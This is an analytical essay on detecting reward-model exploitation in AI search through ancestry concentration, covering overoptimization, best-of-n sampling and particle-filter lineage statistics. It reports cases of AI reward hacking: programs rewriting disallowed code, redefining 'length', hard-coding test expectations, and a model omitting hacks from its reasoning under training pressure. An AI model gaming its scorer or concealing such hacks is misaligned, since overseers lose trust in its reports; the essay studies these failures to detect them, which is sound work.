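# Ancestry concentration as a warning sign that search is exploiting a reward model

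## Searching against a reward model, and the family tree a search leaves

Ancestry concentration measures how much of a current population descends from a few earlier members. Animal breeders use such measures to track how much of a herd's original stock survives. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that improve their outputs by search. These systems generate candidate answers or programs, score them automatically, keep or copy the highest scorers, and repeat. If each new candidate is made by altering an old one, the search leaves a family tree, which can narrow until nearly all current candidates descend from one ancestor.

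A narrow family tree might be a sign that the search is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Automatic scorers have flaws, and a candidate that triggers one can outscore every candidate that doesn't and fill the population with its descendants. No published study appears to have directly tested whether narrowing is good evidence that this has happened, and most of the relevant evidence comes from research with other aims.

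### Selecting for error

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop used in current program search. A language model rewrites a parent program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database stores the new program and its score. The next round draws its parents from the database, favoring those with high scores. A search may run for hundreds or thousands of rounds from a single seed program.

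For many tasks, code cannot check the output, so a reward model scores it. A reward model is a learned model that stands in for the people or outcomes that matter, and developers often train it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. An evaluator written as code serves the same purpose and can fail in the same way. In both cases, the proxy reward is the score the search uses, and the true reward is the quality that score stands for.

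A candidate's proxy reward can be written as P = X + Z, where X is its true quality and Z is the scorer's error. Even if the error averages zero over all candidates, the scorer will on average overestimate the ones it ranks highest. A candidate can rank highly because of its quality, a large error in its favour, or both, so selecting for high P also selects for high Z. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

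How large is the effect? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the answer for a simple case. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero, the expected true quality of a candidate with proxy reward P is

P × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and error have equal variances, the expected value of each is half the score P. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2, even though the error averages zero over the whole pool.

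Inflation of this kind does little harm. The score overstates the winner's quality, but expected true quality still rises whenever the proxy rises, so more search still finds better candidates. In overoptimization, by contrast, more search raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in their experiments, which the formula above cannot produce. They attribute most of it to candidates drifting outside the range of the reward model's training examples. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

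An invented example shows how a rare flaw turns inflation into overoptimization. Suppose the quality of ordinary candidates is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer measures it perfectly. One candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a score of 10, though its true quality is 0. The average error over all candidates is then only 0.01. The table shows the result of drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

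| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the pool contains the trick | Expected proxy reward of the winner | Expected true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Somewhere past 100 candidates, further search starts to lower the true reward, and the proxy column doesn't show the change. Khalaf and colleagues call this turning point the hacking threshold. They prove that for a family of selection methods, including the one in the table, expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

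Here, reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through a flaw in the scorer rather than through true quality. The term describes what a particular candidate does, while overoptimization describes the search as a whole. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure there. One user quoted in the study had watched the system create a new list type and redefine "length" for it.

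Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward, even without a population of candidates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model whose reward was a sum of separate terms, including ones for searching a lot, producing citations that looked grounded, keeping to a format and getting the answer right. The reward for correctness was the hardest to earn. Reward and accuracy rose together early in training, but then reward kept climbing while accuracy on held-out questions fell. The developers suspected that a length limit was cutting answers short and doubled it, but the collapse recurred.

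### Lineages, founders and a small tree

A search produces a family tree when it makes new candidates by copying or altering ones it has kept. Drawing n independent candidates and keeping one produces no tree, because none of them has a parent. A candidate's lineage is the chain of parents from it back to the start of the search. Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, already records the lineage of its programs because it stores each one as a branch of its parent in version control.

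The measure itself comes from pedigree analysis. Boichard, Maignel and Verrier, in *The value of using probabilities of gene origin to measure genetic variability*, define a founder as an ancestor with unknown parents, and give each founder a share of the present population's genes, with the shares summing to one. For a search it is more useful to let founders be the members of any chosen earlier generation. Let p_f be the share of current candidates that descend from founder f. Ancestry concentration is then

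C = Σ p_f²,

and its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of founders. *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse* uses the same formula and explains the result as the number of equally contributing founders that would give the same diversity. With N equal shares, 1/C is exactly N. With unequal shares it is smaller, and when one founder accounts for everything it is 1. C also has a direct reading when each candidate has one parent: it is the chance that two candidates drawn at random, with replacement, go back to the same founder.

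Take a population of six, with founders a to f.

| Generation | Who has children | Shares by founder | C | 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (founders) | 1/6 each | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| 1 | a has two (a1, a2), b has two (b1, b2), c has one (c1), d has one (d1) | a 2/6, b 2/6, c 1/6, d 1/6 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2 | a1 has two, a2 has two, b1 has one, c1 has one | a 4/6, b 1/6, c 1/6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from (4² + 1² + 1²)/6² = 18/36. Three founders still have descendants, but their numbers of descendants are so unequal that the three founders count as two.

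C depends on which generation supplies the founders. Of the six candidates in generation 2, two descend from a1, two from a2, one from b1 and one from c1, so C measured against generation 1 is 10/36, or 0.28. When each candidate has a single parent, C can't fall as the founders move further back, because lineages traced backward can merge but never split. Vesper starts each run from a single seed, so C measured against the seed is 1 in every round and carries no information. The founders therefore have to come from a later generation, a stated distance back from the current one.

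Pedigrees in which each individual has two parents behave differently. Boichard and colleagues give the example of a set of full siblings, who get all their genes from the same two parents. If the grandparents are counted as the founders, the effective number of founders is four, and it doubles with each further generation traced. The same problem arises in searches that combine two parent programs, where a candidate's share must also be divided between its parents.

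### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that one candidate happens upon an exploit and receives an outsized score, so the selection rule selects it as a parent more often. Its descendants would inherit both the exploit and the high score, and within some number of generations they would crowd out the other candidates, narrowing the tree and raising C.

Ishibashi and colleagues come close to stating this when they warn that a single hack with an inflated score could dominate parent selection and spread degenerate strategies through the population. Their experiments show that hacks can earn such scores. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii, and the best valid result was about 2.636. With the stronger of two models and no check for hacks, the highest recorded score exceeded 10 billion.

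Vesper's settings also suggest how a takeover would go. The system divides its population into five "islands" that evolve separately, each holding at most five programs. 70% of the time, it draws a parent from the top fifth of an island, which on a full island is a single program. Once a hack ranks first, a higher score doesn't give it more children, so a hack that scores 3 gets as many as one that scores 10 billion. But the absurdly high score would make the hack permanent, because no honest packing could ever displace it. The system also copies top programs to neighbouring islands at regular intervals, which would spread the hack.

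Even so, the runs without a check produced a valid packing of 2.63599, equal to the best result with the check on. That packing may have been found before the hack, or in a part of the population that the hack had not reached. Best scores cannot show which happened, so they cannot replace a measurement of ancestry.

Such a measurement depends only on which candidate came from which, so it does not rely on the model's account of what it did. Training pressure can remove evidence of hacking from that account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, outside any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while features of its solutions associated with hacking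 became 26% more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

### False alarms and misses

An ancestry alarm is false when the tree narrows without any exploit. The obvious cause is that a truly better candidate also gets more children. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) offers a suggestive example. It followed a line of agents that a search had selected for performance and tested them on a task outside the selection benchmark, writing fast code for graphics processors. The first agent hacked the reward on 55% of the test cases, a later one on 39% and a still later one on 32%. The paper does not identify which changes were responsible, and with 38 test cases the last two figures differ by only two or three cases. But if the descendants of such a line took over a population, an alarm based on ancestry would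 go off while hacking was declining.

Chance is the other cause. Any search that copies some candidates and drops others loses founders, even if all candidates are equally good, so a value of C means little without a baseline for that loss.

Ancestry concentration misses an exploit that leaves the family tree wide, or no narrower than it already was. This can happen because the exploit appears late in the search. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search over rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory, with 1,500 iterations spread over 12 islands. At iteration 1264, a program rewrote code outside the section it was allowed to change, and the researchers discarded it as a reward hack. That left 236 iterations, or about 20 per island if divided evenly, which is little time for one program's descendants to spread.

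Many candidates can also find the same exploit independently. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a study of search over the code that surrounds a language model, includes runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves. Those runs repeatedly produced children that hard-coded the expected distribution of crashes in the test tasks. If such children arise on different branches, a population can fill with hacks while its ancestry stays diverse. The same study reports a perfect score of 100 on 30 tasks where the starting system had scored 46.7. It calls the result an artifact, which was evident from the score alone, without examining ancestry.

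In the small tree above, C could also fall while an exploit spreads. Suppose c's one descendant in generation 2 finds an exploit and has three children, while a's descendants fall to two and b keeps one. Measured against the original founders, C drops from 0.50 to 0.39 because c's line is taking share from a's, the previous leader. One generation later, the exploiting candidate's descendants may hold all six places, raising C to 1. Treating the generation 2 candidates as the founders gives an earlier signal. If the other three candidates in generation 3 have different parents, C rises from 0.17 to 0.33 in one generation. However, C also rose from 0.17 to 0.28 in the first round of the same tree, when there was no exploit.

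## Best-of-n sampling: overoptimization without a family tree

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to search against a reward model. A language model answers the same prompt n times, the reward model scores each answer, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The earlier example of a rare trick worth 10 points used this method. The n answers are sampled independently, so best-of-n shows how far overoptimization can go when there are no lineages to track.

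Soft best-of-n is a variant that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λP), where P is the candidate's proxy reward. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If a few candidates have most of the probability, the effective sample size (one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities) is low, but those candidates are still unrelated to each other.

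### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected output and a single unselected draw. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. For best-of-n,

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from replacing each score with its rank u, the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the winner, E[log u] is −1/n, so the average is log n − (n − 1)/n.

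The bound is 1.84 nats (natural-logarithm units) for 16 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000. At 5.91 nats, a typical winner is about 370 times more likely to come from the selection than from a single draw. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the bound is close when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n samples. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. More sampling can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives more than eight times that.

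### Where the true reward peaks

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed the curve

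R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. Losing the whole gain therefore takes twice the distance d at the peak, or four times the divergence. If a proxy's peak came at n = 16, for example, best-of-n would be no better than a single answer by about n = 4,200.

The researchers chose this curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, which they interpreted as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

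Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence that selection may spend, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The data can't support a larger gain, however hard the search selects. K should therefore grow with log M, because divergence beyond what the data support adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimization.

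Their experiment repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter gold model judged 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The researchers ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. A linear fit in √log M explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variance in these peaks for the three proxy sizes.

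The evidence for the exact form is weaker than those figures suggest. Each fit rests on ten trained models, and for the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. With noise that flipped about a third of the preference labels, log M fit that proxy slightly better than √log M, at 95.4% compared with 95.1%. The data rule out much faster growth, since √M explained only 80.3% in the noiseless case. More data helps slowly under either form. For example, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

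Best-of-n can still be a good method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output beats a reference answer. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. Reward hacking still occurs when n is too large. They also give a variant that penalizes unlikely candidates and whose guaranteed performance does not decay as n grows.

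### Two remedies

Inference-time reward hacking comes from selecting among a finished model's outputs. Khalaf and colleagues define it for any method with a setting θ that strengthens selection, where raising θ increases both the expected proxy reward and the divergence. Hacking occurs if the method has a hacking threshold, a value of θ such that every larger value gives a lower expected true reward. Despite its name, this definition describes overoptimization, because it does not require anyone to find the candidates that exploit a flaw.

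Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks. If r(u) is the true reward at rank u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, and HedgeTune finds the n at which the derivative of this integral with respect to n is zero. For soft best-of-n, it holds n fixed and adjusts λ until proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

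In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n got 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. Tuning also prevented the decline in tests with trained proxies. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward at all score levels, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The main drawback is that tuning requires a calibration sample with true scores, and a reward model is meant to reduce the need for those.

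*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and picks the answer with the highest result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard).

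| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With fewer candidates, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so extra search cut its accuracy by nine-tenths on the reasoning tasks. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems, yet on the other two benchmarks it did better without the reward model than with it, which reflects how bad the reward model was on those tasks. A penalty of this kind measures familiarity rather than quality, so it could also reject a correct answer that takes an unusual route.

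One example shows what the reward model favoured. The problem says that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but a long, neatly numbered response takes half of David's laundry instead and gets 50 pounds, when the correct answer is 100. The reward model ranked this response first of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

### Why ancestry carries no information here

In these experiments, true reward fell, sometimes drastically, among answers with no parent except the prompt. Whatever the scores, the ancestry concentration C of a pool is 1 if the prompt counts as the founder, or 1/n if each answer counts as its own founder. On GSM8K, C with 512 candidates is therefore the same whether 71.5% or 81.1% of the selected answers are correct.

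When several candidates in such a pool share a flaw, it is because the model that wrote them tends to produce it, not because they inherited it from one another. If a trick turns up once in 1,000 draws, a pool of 5,000 contains about five instances, each from a separate draw. A larger pool contains more, and one is enough for the reward model to pick the wrong winner.

The generating model's biases also matter in searches with a family tree. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites, points out that selection makes convergence hard to interpret. Programs may grow alike because the scorer favours a certain form, or because the model tends to produce structures common in its training data. Such biases can lead unrelated lineages to the same flaw.

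### Repeated best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling produces a family tree when each round starts from the previous round's winner. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which a language model writes reward functions for control tasks, receives the code and results of the best candidate so far, and generates n variations.

When a single winner seeds each round, all n candidates have the same parent, so C is exactly 1 when measured against any earlier round. It stays at 1 in every later round, whether the winners are exploiting the scorer or really improving. An alarm based on C would therefore stay on in both cases.

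Seeding each round with several winners makes C informative again, but only if the founders come from far enough back. Suppose the top four candidates in each round have equal numbers of children. If the founders are one round back, C is always 1/4. If they are two rounds back, C ranges from 1/4, when each of the four winners had a different parent, to 1, when all four were siblings. With large rounds and scores that were pure chance, it would average about 0.44. A higher value means that one family is winning more often than chance would predict, which could be due to an exploit or to quality.

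Such narrowing hurts the search even without an exploit. *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves search-engine algorithms, avoids always rewriting the best candidate, since that would quickly make the search stagnate. It sorts programs into a grid by code length and by difference from the rest of the population, and keeps the best program in each cell.

Repetition also allows much stronger selection for the same number of candidates. The divergence bound adds up over rounds when the baseline is a process that passes on a random rewrite each time. Ten rounds of 16 candidates can therefore move the output by up to 18.4 nats, while a single round of 160 can move it by at most 4.1. Whether stronger selection helps depends on the scorer. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (2025) tests a loop of refinement and selection on AI agents. It finds that the quality of the verifier, the component that scores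 the outputs, is critical, and that the gains come mainly from refinement guided by the verifier, not just from the variety of samples.

Quality can fall over many rounds for reasons other than the scorer. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write programs for optimization problems, uses the term "iterative best-of-N sampling" for running several rounds and taking the best program from the whole pool. In a separate test of how many rounds of feedback to give, its quality measure was 0.73 after one round and after five, but 0.67 after ten. The paper attributes the drop to too much feedback overwhelming the model.

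### What to measure instead

The most direct check is to score the winners with a held-out evaluator, a test of quality that the search never sees, and plot the result against n. This doesn't require a new search for each n. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both drew one large pool and averaged over its subsets. Sort N candidates from lowest to highest proxy reward, and let h_i be the held-out score of the i-th. The expected held-out score of a best-of-n winner is then

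Σ h_i × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N,

where C(a, b) here stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that candidate i has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n.

Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the search is exploiting the proxy. A widening gap alone is weak evidence of overoptimization, because ordinary inflation of the proxy score also widens it, even while true quality is still rising. A held-out score that falls as the proxy score rises is a clearer sign.

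The same comparison works for repeated best-of-n, with rounds in place of n. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) applies it to a single chain of revisions, in which one language model rewrites an essay and another scores it. Human annotators rate the essays separately, and the paper counts a significant divergence between their ratings and the model's scores as reward hacking. The check can fail if the held-out evaluator shares the proxy's flaw, because both scores then rise together. Human raters can overlook problems too, but they are less likely to overlook all the ones a reward model does.

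Another possible check is to look for near-duplicates among the top candidates and compare their frequency there with their frequency in the whole pool. In the example of the rare trick, the five instances make up 0.1% of a pool of 5,000 but hold all of the top five places. The comparison is needed because some duplication comes from the generating model. *TurboEvolve* (2026), a program-search system, prompts for several different rewrites in one response partly because separate calls with similar parents can return near-duplicates. A feature common throughout the pool probably comes from the generating model, while one common only at the top is something the scorer rewards. Someone still has to read the candidates to judge whether the feature deserves the reward, since correct answers to a mathematics problem also resemble each other.

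The proxy scores alone can also give a warning. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, correct answers tend to win in small pools and incorrect ones in large pools. The crossover comes at roughly

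n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

When the means differ by 1 point, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the stopping point about a thousandfold.

Because nobody knows which answers are correct in use, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling once the lower distribution has the wider spread and the pool has reached the estimated n*, but never before 32 candidates. Yano and colleagues tested it on 2,878 combinations of problem and model, with 10,000 answers for each. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, it beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where hacking occurred, and used fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising with n, stopping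 early did not improve accuracy.

The method is unreliable when incorrect answers have the higher average score, which a rare exploit could cause. If the trick worth 10 points appeared in the pool and the fit separated it from the other answers, it would form the group with the higher mean, and the method would treat that group as the correct answers. The estimated stopping point would then be about e⁵⁰ candidates, so the search would never stop early.

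## Particle filters: how much lineages merge by chance

To judge whether a narrow family tree is a warning sign, we need to know how narrow it would have become by chance. Statisticians have worked out much of this for particle filters, which are algorithms that track something hidden, such as a robot's position, from noisy measurements. A particle filter keeps a population of guesses, copies those that fit the measurements and drops the rest, so it produces the same kind of family tree as a search over programs.

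### How the filter works

Gordon, Salmond and Smith introduced the standard version, the bootstrap particle filter, in 1993. Suppose a robot has a map of a building and a distance sensor, but its position is unknown. The filter starts with N possible positions, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Propagate: move each particle at random, following a model of how the robot moves.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight proportional to its likelihood, which is the probability of the current sensor reading if the robot were at that position. Scale the weights so that they sum to one.
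3. Resample: draw N new particles from the old ones, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. The new particles all start with equal weight.

Multinomial resampling, the simplest scheme, makes N independent draws. Each new particle copies one old particle, its parent. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that these links give every particle an ancestor in each earlier generation. The weights play the same role as scores in a program search, and some systems replace the likelihood with a learned scorer to guide a language model's reasoning.

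### Weight degeneracy and path degeneracy

Particle filters resample to prevent weight degeneracy, in which a few particles hold almost all the weight. Without resampling, each particle's likelihoods multiply across steps, so a particle whose likelihood is 10% higher than another's at every step would outweigh it 117 to 1 after 50 steps. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, note that the variance of estimates from a filter that never resamples usually grows exponentially with time.

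Resampling causes path degeneracy. Each round leaves some particles without children, so the current population descends from fewer and fewer members of any early generation. In an example from a variant of the filter, reported in *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026), most of the 100 paths traced back from the end of a single run had the same early ancestors.

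Path degeneracy does little harm to the estimate of where the robot is now, because the current particles still occupy many positions, but the estimate of where it started may depend on one surviving founder. *Path storage in the particle filter* (Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler, 2013) notes that under mild conditions the error in the current estimate stays constant over time, while the error over whole paths typically grows at least as fast as the square of the elapsed time.

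Resampling less often slows path degeneracy but lets the weights become more uneven. A common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This is the same quantity as for soft best-of-n,

ESS = 1 / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of particle i. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) describes it as a commonly used diagnostic for weight degeneracy.

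### The chance of sharing a parent

ESS also determines how fast lineages merge. Take two different particles just after multinomial resampling. Each has particle i as its parent with probability w_i, independently of the other, so both have parent i with probability w_i². Adding this up over all possible parents gives the chance that the two are siblings:

Σ w_i² = 1 / ESS.

Koskela and colleagues use this identity to explain why lineages merge quickly when the weights vary a lot. For example, if eight particles have weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the squared weights sum to 0.23. Two offspring then have a 23% chance of sharing a parent, and ESS is about 4.3. With equal weights, the chance would be 12.5%.

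The ancestry concentration C is slightly higher than this, because its two draws can land on the same particle. With the previous generation as the founders, its expected value is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) / ESS,

which is 0.33 for the uneven weights and 0.23 for equal ones. Over a single generation, then, C adds little to ESS, which is available before resampling and free of the luck of the draw. C becomes more useful over several generations, because it accumulates the effects of repeated selection.

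### A neutral baseline

The neutral baseline is the ancestry concentration that a selection procedure produces when all candidates are equally good. For multinomial resampling it follows from the same reasoning. With equal weights, two separate lineages merge with probability 1/N at each step back, so they are still separate after g steps with probability (1 − 1/N)^g. For 64 particles, the chance that they have merged within 50 steps is just under 0.55. The expected value of C is

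1 − (1 − 1/N)^(g+1).

The table gives this baseline for 64 particles, next to the value if the weights were uneven enough to halve ESS at every step.

| Steps back to the founders | Expected C, equal weights | Expected C, ESS of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

After 50 steps without any differences in quality, the population is as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equal founders.

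The time until all N particles share one common ancestor is usually approximated with the Kingman coalescent, a model from population genetics in which lineages merge one pair at a time. With k lineages left, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each merges with probability 1/N at the next step, so the average wait for a merger is 2N/(k(k − 1)) steps. Adding the waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives 2(N − 1), or 126 steps for 64 particles. Merging the last two lineages takes 64 of those steps on average.

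The time to reach a common ancestor also varies widely from run to run. The variance formula that Koskela and colleagues use implies a standard deviation of about 69 steps, more than half the average, so a run that reaches a common ancestor in 60 steps is unremarkable.

In small populations, chance can hide a successful exploit. In the earlier tree of six candidates, an exploit raised C from 0.17 to 0.33 in one generation. But the neutral baseline for six candidates under multinomial resampling is 0.31, and chance alone produces a C of 0.33 or more in 41% of generations. The same formula, with N = 4 and g = 1, gives the value of 0.44 for repeated best-of-n with four winners.

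Jacob and colleagues proved that, even with unequal weights, the expected number of steps back to the common ancestor of all N particles is at most a constant times N log N. The constant doesn't depend on how long the filter has run. The proof requires every likelihood to lie between √ε and 1/√ε, for some ε no greater than 1. This strong assumption excludes even the standard textbook case of linear motion with normally distributed noise.

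The bound is much too loose to serve as a baseline. Its constant is 1 + 8/ε, so even with equal weights (ε = 1) it allows about 2,400 steps for the lineages of 64 particles to merge, 19 times the Kingman figure. The constant also grows as the weights become more uneven, although uneven weights should make lineages merge sooner. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that merging is slowest with equal weights. Simulations by Koskela and colleagues suggest that the bound could be a multiple of N rather than of N log N.

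Jacob and colleagues divide the tree into a "trunk", the single line of descent before the common ancestor, and a "crown", the branches after it. As a run continues, the trunk gets longer, but the bound limits the expected size of the crown. Concentration measured a fixed number of generations back can therefore have a stable baseline, while concentration measured back to the first generation eventually reaches 1.

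### Where the Kingman calculation fails

The Kingman coalescent's assumptions include a large population of constant size and no selection (*Not Just Nₑ Nₑ-more*, 2025). A particle filter selects at every step, so it isn't obvious that the model should apply. Koskela and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of large N, if the likelihoods stay within fixed bounds and random movement quickly erases differences between particles. Time must then be measured by the merger rate, so that steps with uneven weights count for more.

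Their bounds for a finite population are wide. If the largest likelihood is at most four times the smallest, the formula puts the average time to a common ancestor of 64 particles between about 8 and 2,300 steps, even under the most favourable assumption about movement.

The approximation breaks down when one parent has so many children that many lineages merge at once. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, show that the approximation holds if the chance of three particles sharing a parent becomes negligible compared with the chance of two doing so. Under multinomial resampling, the ratio of these chances is Σ w_i³ / Σ w_i². It is 0.016 for 64 equal weights and 0.32 for the eight uneven weights above. If one particle has 90% of the weight, the ratio is 0.9, and most of the population descends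 from that particle after a single step. An exploit with an enormous score would have this effect in any search that selects in proportion to score.

A smaller advantage can also make the calculation wrong if offspring inherit it. Suppose one of 64 founders has a trait that doubles its weight, and all its descendants keep the trait. If chance doesn't eliminate the family early, its size relative to the rest of the population doubles each generation, from 1:63 to about 1:1 after six generations and 65:1 after twelve. C is then about 0.97, compared with a neutral baseline of 0.19.

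ESS stays high during this takeover, never falling below 57 of 64, because most of the population lacks the trait at first and most of it has the trait later. Combining the merger chances calculated from those ESS values gives a predicted C of about 0.2 after twelve generations. The prediction fails because it treats each generation's weights as unrelated to ancestry, when the heavy particles are in fact relatives. Measuring ancestry captures this effect, which is a real advantage because offspring inherit exploits written into a program's code, though they inherit better algorithms too.

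### The resampling scheme changes the baseline

Most users of particle filters prefer schemes that are less random than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling, for example, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per particle, each as long as the particle's weight. It then places N evenly spaced pointers on the interval, shifts them all by the same random amount, and copies each particle once for every pointer in its segment. A particle with weight w therefore gets N·w copies, rounded up or down.

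In the example with eight particles, the one with weight 0.4 has an expected 3.2 copies, so it gets three with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2, which makes 3.6 pairs of siblings on average. The particle with weight 0.2 has an expected 1.6 copies and adds 0.6 pairs on average, while the others never get more than one copy and add none. The total is 4.2 of 28 possible pairs, so two offspring chosen at random share a parent with probability 0.15, compared with 0.23 under multinomial resampling. Brown and colleagues prove that, for any given weights, schemes that round in this way never merge lineages faster on average than multinomial resampling.

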